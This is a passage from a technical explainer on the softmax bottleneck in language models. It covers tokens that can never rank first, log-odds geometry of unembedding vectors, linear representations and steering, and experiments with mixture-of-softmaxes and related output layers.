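*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) applies reasoning of this kind to text generation. Many programs discard tokens whose probability falls below a threshold before sampling the next one. No threshold can keep a good token and drop a bad one if the model ranks the bad one higher. The paper shows that when the softmax bottleneck caused the error, the output matrix can be used to identify which tokens may be affected, whatever their relative probabilities. In the example, a 5 percent threshold would keep man and drop woman, although the output gives no firm ground for preferring either.

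### Tokens that can never rank first

A narrow layer also limits how it can rank the tokens. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) shows that with d = 2, only 12 of the 24 rankings of four tokens are possible without a bias, and 18 with one. For ten tokens, d = 2 without a bias allows 90 of 3,628,800 rankings. All rankings become possible once d reaches V − 1. Changing the vectors changes which rankings are possible but not how many, as long as the vectors have no special alignments, such as parallel sides. The four-token model has parallel sides, so it allows only 8 rankings. Its most and least likely tokens are always at opposite corners, so king can rank first only if woman ranks last.

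In more severe cases, a token can never be the single most likely one. For example, if we add a fifth token, noble, with the vector (1, 0), it lies at the midpoint between king and woman, so without a bias its logit is always the average of theirs. An average cannot exceed the larger of the two numbers, so noble can tie for first place but never hold it alone. Noble is also the midpoint between queen and man. Each pair's combined probability must be at least twice noble's, so noble's probability cannot exceed 20 percent.

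In general, a token can never be the single most probable next token if its vector lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Its logit is then the same weighted average of the other tokens' logits, so it can never be larger than all of them. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, will never produce such a token, but sampling from the probabilities still can.

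David Demeter, Gregory Kimmel and Doug Downey described this effect in *Stolen Probability* (2020). According to Grivas and colleagues, Demeter's team found that recurrent models gave such interior words less probability than a smoothed count-based model did, and that the effect began to fade as the width grew to 200. Their method for finding interior tokens was approximate. When it was compared with an exact method on the first 10 dimensions of one model, nearly every token it flagged was interior, but it found only 68 percent of the interior tokens. It also did not handle a bias term, which can make an interior token the most probable one.

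Grivas and colleagues built an exact test that includes the bias. Token t can rank first if some h satisfies

(uᵢ − uₜ) · h + (bᵢ − bₜ) < 0 for every other token i

Token t can rank first if some hidden state h satisfies V − 1 linear inequalities in d unknowns, one inequality for each other token. A linear programme either finds such an h or proves that none exists. It looks for the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the region where t ranks first, so it also measures how large that region is. Solving a linear programme for every token would take too long, so a faster search runs first. The search starts with h equal to the token's own vector. If another token ranks higher, it reflects h across the surface where the two tie, and it repeats this for up to 2,500 steps. Only tokens for which the search finds no suitable h go to the linear programme.

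They ran the procedure on 7 language models and 143 translation models, limiting each entry of h to between −100 and 100:

| Models | Number tested | d | Number with tokens that can never rank first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa and GPT-2 | 7 | 768 or 1,024 | 0 |
| Helsinki-NLP translation models | 32 | 512 | 13 |
| FAIR translation models | 4 | 1,024 | 0 |
| Edinburgh translation models | 82 | 500 or 512 | 0 |
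| Bergamot translation models | 25 | 256 to 1,024 | 0 |

Every token in the language models could rank first, and checking this took fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. In each of the 13 affected translation models, between 1 and 184 tokens could never rank first. These were mostly single characters or garbled strings. Only two were word stems: "erecti", from a Bulgarian-English model, and a capitalised form of the Russian for "preliminary". Both models could still write these words using other tokens, so the practical effect was small.

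Width alone does not predict which models contain such tokens. The Edinburgh models contain none, though they are about as wide as the Helsinki models, and some Bergamot models contain none at half that width. Chance also affects how tight the geometry is. The Edinburgh group trained several Chinese-English models that differ only in their random starting weights, and 8 tokens needed the exact test in one, 3 in another and 366 in a third.

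Passing the test shows only that some vector h would put the token first, not that the blocks ever compute such a vector. Grivas and colleagues suspect that regions that are hard for their search to find may also be hard for training to reach. All the language models they tested date from 2020 or earlier, so the result does not directly cover current models with larger vocabularies and wider hidden states.

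### Two dimensions are enough for the top token

Choosing the unembedding vectors freely removes much of this difficulty. Godey and Artzi prove that if the blocks can output any hidden state, a model with d = 2 and a vocabulary of any size can give the most likely token of every context the right probability to any desired accuracy.

The proof places the tokens' vectors at different points on a circle of radius 1 and uses the same vectors for every context. The hidden state that favours a token is that token's vector multiplied by α. No other point on the circle lies as far in that direction, so the token ranks first for every positive α. At α = 0 all V tokens have probability 1/V, and as α grows the favoured token's probability approaches 1. The most likely token of any distribution has a probability of at least 1/V, so some α gives it exactly that probability.

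This requires very long hidden states. If 50,000 tokens are evenly spaced on the circle, neighbours are 2π / 50,000 radians apart, or about 0.000126. For a hidden state of length α, the favoured token's logit is α and its neighbours' logits are α × cos(0.000126), so the gap is about α × 0.0000000079. A gap of 8, which gives the favoured token 99.9 percent of the probability, requires α to be about one billion. Commonly used 32-bit floating-point numbers are 64 apart near one billion, so the logits of neighbours would round to the same value.

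High-dimensional vectors avoid this problem because there is room to keep them apart. With 50,000 random vectors of length 1 in 2,880 dimensions, any two are nearly perpendicular, and a hidden state of length about 15.5 is enough to give a chosen token 99 percent probability. On the circle, the same probability requires a length of about 670 million.

The circle also gives no control over how the other tokens share the remaining probability. At α of about 100 million, the favoured token has 50 percent, each of its two neighbours has 23 percent, and the next two have about 2 percent each. The same neighbours get these probabilities in every context where the token is favoured this strongly.

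Minimizing the loss also does not necessarily give the top token its true probability. In the previous section's language with four contexts, the model with the lowest loss gave the top token 0.64 instead of 0.7. A hidden state with a slightly larger norm would raise this to exactly 0.7, but the other tokens would get 0.137, 0.137 and 0.027 instead of 0.1 each, and the loss would rise from 1.001 to 1.010. These errors are harmless for greedy decoding, where only the top token matters, and Godey and Artzi conclude that the more serious obstacle lies in training.

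### Getting the top m tokens right

Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, prove that even an output matrix with random entries can produce accurate probabilities for the m most likely tokens at once, for rather large m. Their experiments on random and trained matrices support their bounds. They also derive an upper limit on the number of probabilities that any trained output matrix can specify, and question whether the bottleneck does much harm to language models' capabilities.

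A rough estimate shows why random vectors do so well. Suppose the entries of U are independent random numbers, scaled so that each vector has a length of about 1. Pick m tokens and take the shortest hidden state that gives each of them a logit of 1. The logits of the other tokens are then random, with a mean of 0 and a variance of about m / (d − m). The largest of V such numbers is about √(2 ln V × m / (d − m)), which stays below 1 as long as

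m < d / (1 + 2 ln V)

With the dimensions of gpt-oss, this gives about 113 tokens. Lengthening the hidden state then makes all the other tokens as unlikely as desired, and a small extra adjustment sets the odds among the chosen tokens. The estimate is conservative because a hidden state other than the shortest may work better, and it applies to a typical choice of m tokens, not every choice. For m = 1 and 10,000 tokens, it requires a width of about 20. Similarly, Grivas and colleagues found that in a layer of 10,000 tokens with random weights, every token should be able to rank first once d exceeds 30.

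Carefully chosen vectors do better still. If each token i has its own distinct number tᵢ and the unembedding vector (tᵢ, tᵢ², …, tᵢᵈ), then its logit is a polynomial in tᵢ whose coefficients are the entries of h. The model can favour any set of m tokens by using the polynomial −∏(t − tⱼ)², where the product runs over the tokens j in the set. This polynomial is zero at the chosen tokens and negative at all others. It has degree 2m, so h has enough entries to represent it whenever m is at most d / 2. Its constant term can be dropped because adding the same number to every logit does not change the softmax output. Scaling the polynomial up pushes the probabilities of the other tokens toward zero, and adding a second polynomial sets the relative probabilities within the set. With d = 2,880, a model could in principle produce any distribution over any 1,440 tokens as closely as desired. The powers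 involved are far too large for a computer to handle, so this construction, like the circle, shows only what is mathematically possible.

No choice of vectors can improve on d / 2 for every set of tokens, unless the vocabulary is so small that there is no bottleneck. Any d + 2 tokens have a product constraint among them, because their d + 2 weights only have to satisfy d + 1 equations. Without a bias, the tokens with positive weights have the same weighted average logit as those with negative weights, so neither group can rank wholly above the other. When d is even, the smaller group has at most d / 2 + 1 tokens, which is 1,441 for gpt-oss's width and a pair, like king and woman, for d = 2. Every narrow output layer therefore has a blocked group of at most this size, although a blocked group of over a thousand tokens would rarely matter in practice.

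Trained vectors differ from both random and ideal ones because training places related words in related positions. This regularity creates constraints among a few tokens, such as the parallelogram, which can prevent a particular pair from being the two most probable tokens even when most sets of a hundred tokens are unproblematic. Good results for typical sets are therefore compatible with Chang and McCallum's findings on diagonal pairs. It is still unclear how often real contexts call for a blocked combination, but related words are often alternatives in the same context.

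*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) cites both Grivas and colleagues and Basri and Jacobs as evidence that the bottleneck partly limits models in practice. Both papers confirm that the limit exists, but their main results suggest it does little harm in practice. Grivas and colleagues found almost no harm to the top token, and Basri and Jacobs found accurate probabilities for many top tokens at once. The stronger evidence of practical harm comes from pairs of related words, though even there the fine-tuned GPT-2 did much worse than its own vectors seem to allow.

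## Why differences between unembedding vectors carry log-odds

When the unembedding vectors of king, queen, man and woman form a parallelogram, some pairs of these words cannot be the two most likely next tokens, and a single direction separates the male words from the female ones. Both effects follow from the same formula for the log-odds of two tokens.

### The normaliser cancels

Subtracting one token's log-probability from another's in the same context removes log Z:

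log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (uᵢ − uⱼ) · h + (bᵢ − bⱼ)

The log-odds of one token over another are the inner product of the hidden state with the difference between their unembedding vectors, plus a constant if the layer has biases. In the four-token model with h = (1, 0.5), king minus queen is (0, 2), so the log-odds of king over queen are 1. King minus man is (2, 0), so the log-odds of king over man are 2.

Without a bias, doubling the hidden state doubles every log-odds exactly, which is not true of the log-probabilities.

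The V − 1 log-odds against one reference token also determine all V next-token probabilities, which is why *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (2026) describes the logits as a redundant representation. With "woman" as the reference, "king", "queen" and "man" have log-odds of 3, 2 and 1. Dividing e³, e², e and 1 by their sum, 31.19, gives back the probabilities 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032.

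In a model that caps its logits, as Gemma 4 does, the log-odds are not linear in h. For logits of 25 and 24, the usual form of the cap shrinks the log-odds from 1 to 0.55.

### Only differences have meaning

For compression, Kadav and colleagues added the same vector to every unembedding vector. This doesn't change the differences between unembedding vectors, so it doesn't change any log-odds. Comparing unembedding vectors directly can therefore be misleading.

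In the four-token model, the cosine similarity is 0.6 between king and queen and −1 between man and woman. Subtracting the average of the four vectors, (1, 0), from each gives (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both cosines are now 0, but the model makes the same predictions. The cosine similarity between two tokens' vectors therefore depends on where training happened to place the origin.

The predictions do not fully determine the differences either. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A and every hidden state by the inverse transpose of A leaves the logits unchanged. In the toy model, for example, one such transformation turns each unembedding vector (x, y) into (x, x + y) and the hidden state (1, 0.5) into (0.5, 0.5). King becomes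 (2, 3), and its logit is still 2.5. But king minus man is now (2, 2) while king minus queen is still (0, 2), so the angle between royalty and gender has changed from 90 to 45 degrees.

Parallel differences stay parallel under every such change, so it makes sense to look for parallelism. Comparing the directions of different concepts also requires choosing an inner product, and Park, Choe and Veitch propose one that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently of each other. The idea that models represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

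### Adding a vector to the hidden state

Replacing h by h + v changes the log-odds of tokens i and j by (uᵢ − uⱼ) · v. This change does not depend on h, so adding v changes a given pair's log-odds by the same amount in every context. Steering means adding such a vector to push a model's output towards a concept.

Adding v = (0, −1) to h = (1, 0.5) in the four-token model gives:

| Token | Probability at (1, 0.5) | Probability at (1, −0.5) |
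|---|---|---|
| king | 0.644 | 0.237 |
| queen | 0.237 | 0.644 |
| man | 0.087 | 0.032 |
| woman | 0.032 | 0.087 |

King minus queen and man minus woman are both (0, 2), whose inner product with v is −2, so the log-odds of both pairs fall from +1 to −1. King minus man and queen minus woman are both (2, 0), which is perpendicular to v, so the log-odds of each royal word against its common counterpart stay at 2, which corresponds to odds of e², or about 7.4.

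Depending on the vectors, a shift that changes gender can also change the odds of royal against common. Suppose king is (2, 1.5) and queen is (2, −0.5), while man and woman are unchanged. The four vectors still form an exact parallelogram and king minus queen is still (0, 2), but king minus man is now (2, 0.5). Adding (0, −1) to the hidden state lowers the log-odds of king against queen and of man against woman by 2, as before. It also lowers the log-odds of royal against common by 0.5, so the odds fall from 9.5 to 5.8.

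For v to change gender alone, it must be perpendicular to (2, 0.5), as (0.25, −1) is. This vector moves both gender pairs from +1 to −1 and keeps the royal odds at 9.5. In this skewed model, the vector that changes only gender is not parallel to the difference that measures gender.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that words' probabilities can change even when the log-odds between them do not. If we add a fifth token, heir, with the vector (0, −3), to the original vectors, then adding (0, −1) to h raises heir's logit from −1.5 to 1.5 and its probability from 1.2 to 19 percent. The odds among the other four words are the same as in the table, but together they lose 18 percentage points to heir, a word with no gender.

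### The mean unembedding vector

The log-probability of a single token is harder to handle than log-odds because log Z remains in it. How log Z responds to a small change in h follows from the chain rule. Each term exp(zᵢ) has the gradient exp(zᵢ) uᵢ, and dividing the sum of these by Z gives

∇ log Z = Σ pᵢ uᵢ = μ

This is the mean of all the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's own probabilities. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to h is then

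∇ log pᵢ = uᵢ − μ

Statisticians know the result from exponential families, which are distributions whose log-probabilities, apart from a normaliser, are linear in some parameters. *FishBack* (2026) writes the output layer in this form, with h as the parameters.

For the four-token model at h = (1, 0.5), the mean is

μ = 0.644 (2, 1) + 0.237 (2, −1) + 0.087 (0, 1) + 0.032 (0, −1) ≈ (1.76, 0.46)

The gradient for king is (0.24, 0.54). King's own vector, (2, 1), points mostly along the royal coordinate, but the fastest way to make king more likely is to move mostly along the male coordinate, because the model already gives royal words 88 percent of the probability and male words only 73 percent.

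The mean μ changes with the hidden state. At (2, 1), μ is (1.96, 0.76), and the gradient for king has shrunk to (0.04, 0.24). Subtracting the gradients of two tokens cancels μ and leaves uᵢ − uⱼ, which is the same in every context. Adding one vector to all the unembedding vectors shifts μ by the same vector, so the gradients stay the same.

This also proves the condition from Ganea and colleagues that earlier sections relied on. If q is the true distribution, the gradient of the expected log-probability with respect to the hidden state is Σ qᵢ uᵢ − μ. This gradient is zero at the hidden state with the lowest loss, so the average unembedding vector under q must equal μ, the average under the model's distribution.

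Park, Nief and colleagues use μ as a second set of coordinates for the model's predictions. The derivative of μ with respect to h is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors under the model's probabilities. If the unembedding differences span all d dimensions, this matrix is positive definite, so different hidden states always have different μ.

Two contexts can be blended in either set of coordinates. Averaging their hidden states averages their log-odds, which favours tokens that are likely in both contexts. Park, Nief and colleagues describe averaging their values of μ, by contrast, as a linear mixture of the two distributions. I think this is exact only where the output layer can produce the mixture. In the four-token model, the hidden state (2, 2) gives king 96 percent and (−2, −2) gives woman 96 percent. A true mixture would give king and woman 48 percent each, but both ways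 of averaging lead to (0, 0), where every token has 25 percent.

### From word pairs to a concept

The log-odds formula holds for any two tokens and any weights. Even in an untrained model with random weights, the log-odds of "king" against "Tuesday" are linear in h. Linearity for one pair is therefore not evidence that a model has learned a concept.

If king minus queen, man minus woman and dozens of other male-female differences all pointed the same way, that would be evidence of structure learned in training, because the algebra does not make differences parallel. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the differences of two unrelated random pairs are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine usually within 0.03 of zero.

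Park, Choe and Veitch define a concept as any factor of variation that can be changed in isolation, such as the gender of the person a word refers to. They consider concepts with two values and write the gender concept as male⇒female, since the order determines the sign of the direction. A counterfactual pair is two words that differ only in the concept, such as king and queen or man and woman. They assume that the concept's value can be read from the word itself.

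A vector g represents the concept if the unembedding difference of every counterfactual pair is a positive multiple of g:

u(queen) − u(king) = α g, with α > 0

The factor α can differ from pair to pair, but g cannot. Their Theorem 2.2 follows in two steps. The log-odds of queen against king are the inner product of h with u(queen) − u(king), and by the definition this equals

log(p(queen) / p(king)) = α g · h

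If the next word is one of the two in a pair, g · h determines which is more likely, and the same number does this for every pair. The model has no biases. If it did, each pair's log-odds would also include its own constant, so a change in h could make the female word the more likely one in some pairs before others.

The theorem covers one pair at a time, which matters when α varies. Suppose man and woman are (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), so their difference is half as long as the difference between king and queen. At h = (1, 0.5), the odds of a male word against a female one are 2.56. At (−1, 0.5), where common words dominate, they are 1.75. Since g · h is the same in both contexts, it determines the overall odds of male against female words only if the differences have equal lengths as well as a shared direction.

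Researchers more often find a concept by fitting a linear probe, a regression that predicts the concept from the hidden state. If the French text in the data were mostly about men, a probe for gender could also pick up whether the text is French. Park, Choe and Veitch argue that an unembedding direction avoids this because it comes from word pairs that differ only in the concept.

They also work out which vector to add to h. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and English⇒French are separable, as king, queen, roi and reine show, but English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not. The vector to add for a concept must have a positive inner product with the concept's own direction, g, and zero inner product with the direction of every separable concept. If there are d − 1 separable concepts whose directions, together with g, span the space, these conditions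 determine the vector up to its length. In the skewed model above, royalty is the only other concept, and the solution is (0.25, −1).

Adding this vector raises the odds of the female word in every gender pair and leaves the odds within every pair for a separable concept unchanged. The guarantee covers only the odds within pairs, so a word like "heir" can still gain probability.

The definition needs words that are single tokens, and many are not. LLaMA-2's tokeniser splits princess into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no single unembedding vector. The token for the French word "est" (east) also appears in English words such as estuary, and the same vector is used for both. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) adds that a single pair can differ in several concepts at once, and that truthfulness has no word pairs.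 *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the Golden Gate Bridge as another concept without word pairs, although researchers found a direction for it inside Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Why training might make the differences parallel

Suppose a layer without biases gives king against queen the same log-odds as man against woman in some context. Then

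(u(king) − u(queen) − u(man) + u(woman)) · h = 0

If this holds in d contexts with linearly independent hidden states, the vector in brackets must be zero, because only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. The two differences are then equal. They can also be equal when the log-odds of the two pairs differ by the same constant in every context, for example because text mentions kings more often than queens by some fixed factor, since a bias can absorb that constant.

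*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) presents a simplified theory of language in which this kind of matching can occur. The theory uses a set of yes-or-no concepts, and each combination of their values corresponds to exactly one token. A context settles some concepts and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender, so the probabilities of "king" and "queen" depend on how likely each gender is given the settled concepts.

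Theorem 3 of Jiang and colleagues assumes that, in every context that leaves a concept open, the model gives the same log-odds to every pair of tokens that differ only in that concept. These pairs' unembedding differences therefore have the same inner product with the hidden state of each such context, so their projections onto the span of those hidden states are equal. They state that the projected differences are parallel, but their proof shows that the projected differences are equal.

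The result does not apply to directions outside that space. If the context determines the gender, the wrong word has a true probability of zero, so the log-odds would have to be infinite.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is also strict. It requires a concept's log-odds to be the same in every context that leaves the concept open, which holds if the concepts are statistically independent. In real text, a sentence about a nurse and one about a mechanic can both leave the person's gender open but make different pronouns likely.

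A weaker result holds for concepts that depend on each other. If a concept has direct links to k others, the projected differences lie in a space of at most 2ᵏ dimensions. With no links, this space is a single direction, but with three it could have up to eight dimensions.

Their second argument, which they consider their main contribution, starts from the contexts that Theorem 3 leaves out. When a context settles the gender, the loss keeps falling as the log-odds of the right word against the wrong one grow, so training keeps pushing them up. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the problem. They fix one hidden state f₁ for a context that settles the concept one way and another, f₀, for the opposite case. For every pair, gradient descent then adjusts the difference Δ to reduce

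exp(−Δ · f₁) + exp(Δ · f₀)

This is a small classification problem in which Δ has to separate f₁ from f₀. An earlier result on gradient descent shows that, with a loss of this shape, the direction of Δ converges to the one that separates the two points by the widest margin. The two points are the same for every pair, so every pair's Δ converges to the same direction, whatever the pair's starting vectors were.

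For example, let f₁ = (1, 2) be the vector for a royal context that establishes that the person is male, and f₀ = (1, −2) the vector for one that establishes that the person is female. The margin is widest when Δ points along (0, 1), both for king and queen and for man and woman. The inner products only have to grow with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so traces of the starting vectors can fade slowly.

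If the hidden states are also trained, and all vectors start perpendicular with suitable equal lengths, the differences also align with f₁ − f₀. Random starting vectors in many dimensions roughly satisfy this condition. In such a model, the direction that measures gender would also be a good one to add to a hidden state. But the proof lets the hidden states grow without limit, which normalisation prevents in a real transformer. It also ignores every context that does not determine the concept's value. Jiang and colleagues argue that the remaining contexts dominate the geometry because probabilities near zero require the largest inner products.

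Simulations of the full problem used three to seven concepts. The links between concepts were random, as were the conditional probabilities, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so nothing in the setup forced the log-odds to match. After training, the average cosine similarity between unembedding differences for the same concept was between 0.97 and 1.00.

That supports the second argument, though the width of the layer may have contributed to the result. The hidden width equalled the number of concepts, so a model with seven concepts had only 7 dimensions for its 128 possible outputs, which leaves little room for 64 pairs to have separate directions. LLaMA-2 showed a similar pattern, with much weaker alignment.

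The one-to-one match between tokens and combinations of concepts is another unrealistic assumption, since synonyms share a meaning and many words have several. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) drop it in *I Predict Therefore I Am*. They assume that concepts generate both the context and the next token, and show that h is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of the possible concept combinations given the context. The proof requires d + 1 tokens for which subtracting one token's unembedding vector from the others gives vectors that span all d dimensions, which is almost certain for randomly initialised weights. When a context and its next token do not determine the concepts exactly, the proof also requires those d + 1 tokens to carry nearly the same information about the concepts, a condition that words like king and queen would violate.

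Liu and colleagues also assume that the model has learned the true next-token distribution, as is standard in this kind of proof. The rank theorem shows that a layer that is too narrow cannot do this, so the exact result does not apply to it as stated. A close approximation might be enough, but their theorem does not bound the error in h that results from error in the predictions.

Lee and colleagues stress that, even where the assumptions hold, the theorems of Park, Choe and Veitch and of Jiang's group apply only to the last layer. The log-odds formula requires that only a linear map and a softmax follow h. A vector from an earlier block still passes through attention and feedforward layers, so its effect on the log-odds is generally not linear.

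## Experiments with mixtures and other replacement output layers

The rank limit and the linear log-odds both result from a linear map followed by a single softmax. Between 2017 and 2023, several groups changed one of these two steps to remove the limit. The most successful replacement averages several softmaxes. It lowered perplexity by 5 to 13 percent in the recurrent networks of 2017, but by less than 1 percent in GPT-2. It needs much more computation, and a replication study disputes that higher rank caused the gain.

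### How a mixture of softmaxes works

Yang and colleagues proposed the mixture of softmaxes in the same paper as the rank theorem. The layer takes the last hidden state, g, and computes the next-token probabilities in four steps:

1. It multiplies g by K different matrices and applies the tanh function to each result, which gives K hidden vectors h₁ to h_K of d numbers each.
2. It computes K scores that are linear in g and turns them into weights π₁ to π_K with a small softmax, so the weights are positive and add up to one.
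3. It multiplies every hidden vector by the same output matrix U and applies a separate softmax to each set of logits.
4. It averages the K resulting distributions, using the weights from step 2.

The probability of token i is therefore

pᵢ = Σₖ πₖ exp(uᵢ · hₖ) / Zₖ

where Zₖ is the normaliser of the k-th softmax.

In the four-token model, take two hidden vectors, (4, 4) and (−4, −4), and weight them half each. The first gives king 99.9 percent, and the second gives woman 99.9 percent. Their average gives king and woman 49.97 percent each and leaves 0.03 percent each for queen and man. A single softmax with the same unembedding vectors cannot give king and woman more than 25 percent each in an equal split. (Tanh keeps every entry between −1 and 1, so a real layer would need unembedding vectors five times as long and hidden vectors of (0.8, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.8), which give the same logits.)

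The order of the steps matters, since averaging the two hidden vectors before the softmax gives (0, 0), and every token then gets 25 percent. Averaging the logits has the same effect, because the logits are linear in the hidden vector. Yang and colleagues built this variant as a control and called it a mixture of contexts. It has as many weights as the mixture of softmaxes, but it is equivalent to an ordinary softmax with one hidden vector, Σₖ πₖ hₖ, so the rank limit still applies.

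The mixture's log-probabilities can have a rank far above d + 1 because the logarithm of a sum does not separate into a linear part and a normaliser. They still depend only on the vector g, which had 620 entries in the main Penn Treebank model. The predictions for all contexts therefore lay on a curved surface of at most 620 dimensions inside a space of 10,000. The curvature allows the high rank, but the model cannot reach every distribution in the space.

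### The original experiments

Yang and colleagues added their layer to AWD-LSTM, a recurrent network with strong regularisation (methods such as dropout that keep a model from memorising its training text). AWD-LSTM was close to the best published model on two small data sets, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. For the much larger 1B Word set, they used a plainer recurrent network without dropout. The table gives perplexity on the test text.

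| Data set | Vocabulary | Softmax | Mixture | Weights, softmax | Weights, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 10,000 | 57.3 | 54.44 | 24 million | 22 million |
| WikiText-2 | 33,278 | 65.8 | 61.45 | 33 million | 35 million |
| 1B Word | 100,000 | 42.77 | 37.10 | 119 million | 113 million |

The mixtures used 15 components on the small datasets and 7 on 1B Word. Their unembedding vectors were shorter than those of the softmax models to keep the total model size similar, with 280 entries instead of 400 on Penn Treebank. With dynamic evaluation, in which the model keeps training on the test text it has already read, the mixture reached a perplexity of 47.69 on Penn Treebank and 40.68 on WikiText-2, compared with 51.1 and 44.3 for the softmax.

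The 1B Word result is the hardest to explain by regularisation. The mixture had lower perplexity than the softmax on the training text as well (36.39 against 41.47), and the gap between training and test perplexity was similar for both models. Yang's team had not tuned the mixture's settings.

The control gave a less clear answer. Without the final fine-tuning step, test perplexities were as follows:

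| Output layer | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 58.95 | 65.40 |
| Mixture of contexts | 57.55 | 65.98 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 55.97 | 63.33 |

A mixture of contexts, which mixes the hidden vectors and cannot raise the rank limit, gave nearly half of the mixture of softmaxes' improvement on Penn Treebank and none of it on WikiText-2. On transcribed telephone conversations, perplexity fell from 34.66 to 33.29 with a mixture of contexts and to 32.73 with a mixture of softmaxes, so the mixture of contexts gave about 70 percent of the gain.

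Yang and colleagues then measured the rank of each model's log-probabilities directly. They stacked the log-probabilities for every position in the Penn Treebank test text into a matrix and counted the singular values larger than rounding error. The softmax model, with d = 400, had a rank of 400. The mixture of contexts had a rank of 280, equal to its width, and the mixture of softmaxes had a rank of 9,981, close to the maximum of 10,000.

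Varying the number of components gave a series in which rank and perplexity improved together:

| Components | Rank | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,467 | 58.62 |
| 5 | 8,930 | 57.36 |
| 10 | 9,973 | 56.33 |
| 15 | 9,981 | 55.97 |
| 20 | 9,981 | 56.17 |

They read this as strong support for the theory. But each extra component also adds weights, so the series cannot separate the effect of rank from that of size. The three-component mixture had about 16 times the rank of the softmax model, but its perplexity was only 0.3 lower.

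To test whether mixtures help when there is no rank limit, they also trained models that predict one character at a time. The data set, text8, contains only letters and spaces, so a model with a width in the hundreds has more dimensions than the vocabulary has characters, and the limit doesn't apply. The loss was 1.49 bits per character with the softmax and 1.49 or 1.50 with the mixtures. This is good evidence that a mixture does not always improve on a softmax model of equal size, although a one-layer character model differs from the word models in more than vocabulary size.

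The mixture of softmaxes also predicted different words from the mixture of contexts. In an article about Poland, the Soviet Union and political change, the word after "south" was "african". The mixture of softmaxes had "africa", "african", "korea" and "korean" among its top five predictions, while the mixture of contexts gave the end of the sentence a probability of 38 percent and had no place name in its top five.

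Computing K softmaxes over the whole vocabulary slows training. Yang and colleagues reported a two- to threefold slowdown in most settings, but it ranged from 1.2 times (5 components, Penn Treebank) to 6.4 times (15 components, WikiText-2, one GPU). Memory accounts for much of this range, because a large batch no longer fits on one GPU and must be processed in pieces. With three GPUs, the slowdown on WikiText-2 fell from 6.4 to 2.9 times.

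### Functions that bend the logits

Kanai and colleagues looked for a way to break the rank limit without extra weights. Their sigsoftmax multiplies each exponential by a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)):

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) σ(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) σ(zⱼ)

This equals an ordinary softmax applied to 2z − log(1 + exp(z)) instead of z. The function leaves large positive logits almost unchanged and nearly doubles large negative ones. This nonlinearity lets the rank exceed d + 1. It also means that adding a constant to every logit changes the predictions, unlike with a softmax.

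They trained each model ten times with different random starting weights. They also tried two simpler functions in place of the exponential, a sigmoid alone and a ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero). The table gives ranks and average test perplexities after fine-tuning, without dynamic evaluation.

| Function | Rank, Penn Treebank | Perplexity, Penn Treebank | Rank, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, WikiText-2 |
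|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 402 | 57.0 | 402 | 64.7 |
| Sigsoftmax | 4,640 | 56.6 | 5,465 | 64.2 |
| Sigmoid | 1,304 | 56.4 | 463 | 68.2 |
| ReLU | 8,243 | 1,240 | 31,400 | 593 |

The softmax rank of 402 equals d + 2 for a layer with d = 400 and a bias. Sigsoftmax multiplied the rank by more than ten and lowered perplexity by about 0.5, which on Penn Treebank is no larger than the spread between runs. With dynamic evaluation, the gain on Penn Treebank grew to 1.3. The ReLU layer had the highest rank of the four, but it was useless as a language model because its gradients are unstable and training failed. A high rank alone therefore does not guarantee good predictions.

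Ganea and colleagues generalised the idea by letting training choose the bend. In their layer,

pᵢ = exp(f(uᵢ · h)) / Σⱼ exp(f(uⱼ · h))

where f is an increasing function that all tokens share. Sigsoftmax is the special case f(z) = 2z − log(1 + exp(z)). They built f from up to a million short straight pieces with positive slopes, so evaluating it takes only two table lookups per logit. They proved that requiring f to be increasing costs nothing in rank: if any function applied entry by entry gives a table a certain rank, some increasing function gives it at least that rank. They also note that a full-rank table need not be close to the true one, which is why they learn f instead of fixing it.

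In a synthetic test they drew 100,000 random distributions and gave each its own freely adjustable hidden state, so that no network stood between the data and the output layer. The learned function usually beat both the softmax and the mixture there, especially with a small width and a large vocabulary. On real text the mixture kept its lead:

| Output layer | Penn Treebank | Seconds per epoch | WikiText-2 | Seconds per epoch |
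|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 58.37 | 60 | 65.22 | 120 |
| Learned function | 57.25 | 70 | 64.86 | 150 |
| Mixture of 15 softmaxes | 56.43 | 150 | 63.33 | 550 |
| Mixture with learned function | 56.02 | 220 | not run | not run |

In Ganea and colleagues' timings, the mixture takes 2.5 to 4.6 times as long as the softmax, although they say it requires several orders of magnitude more computation. For WikiText-2, they report the mixture's previously published perplexity because their own run took too long.

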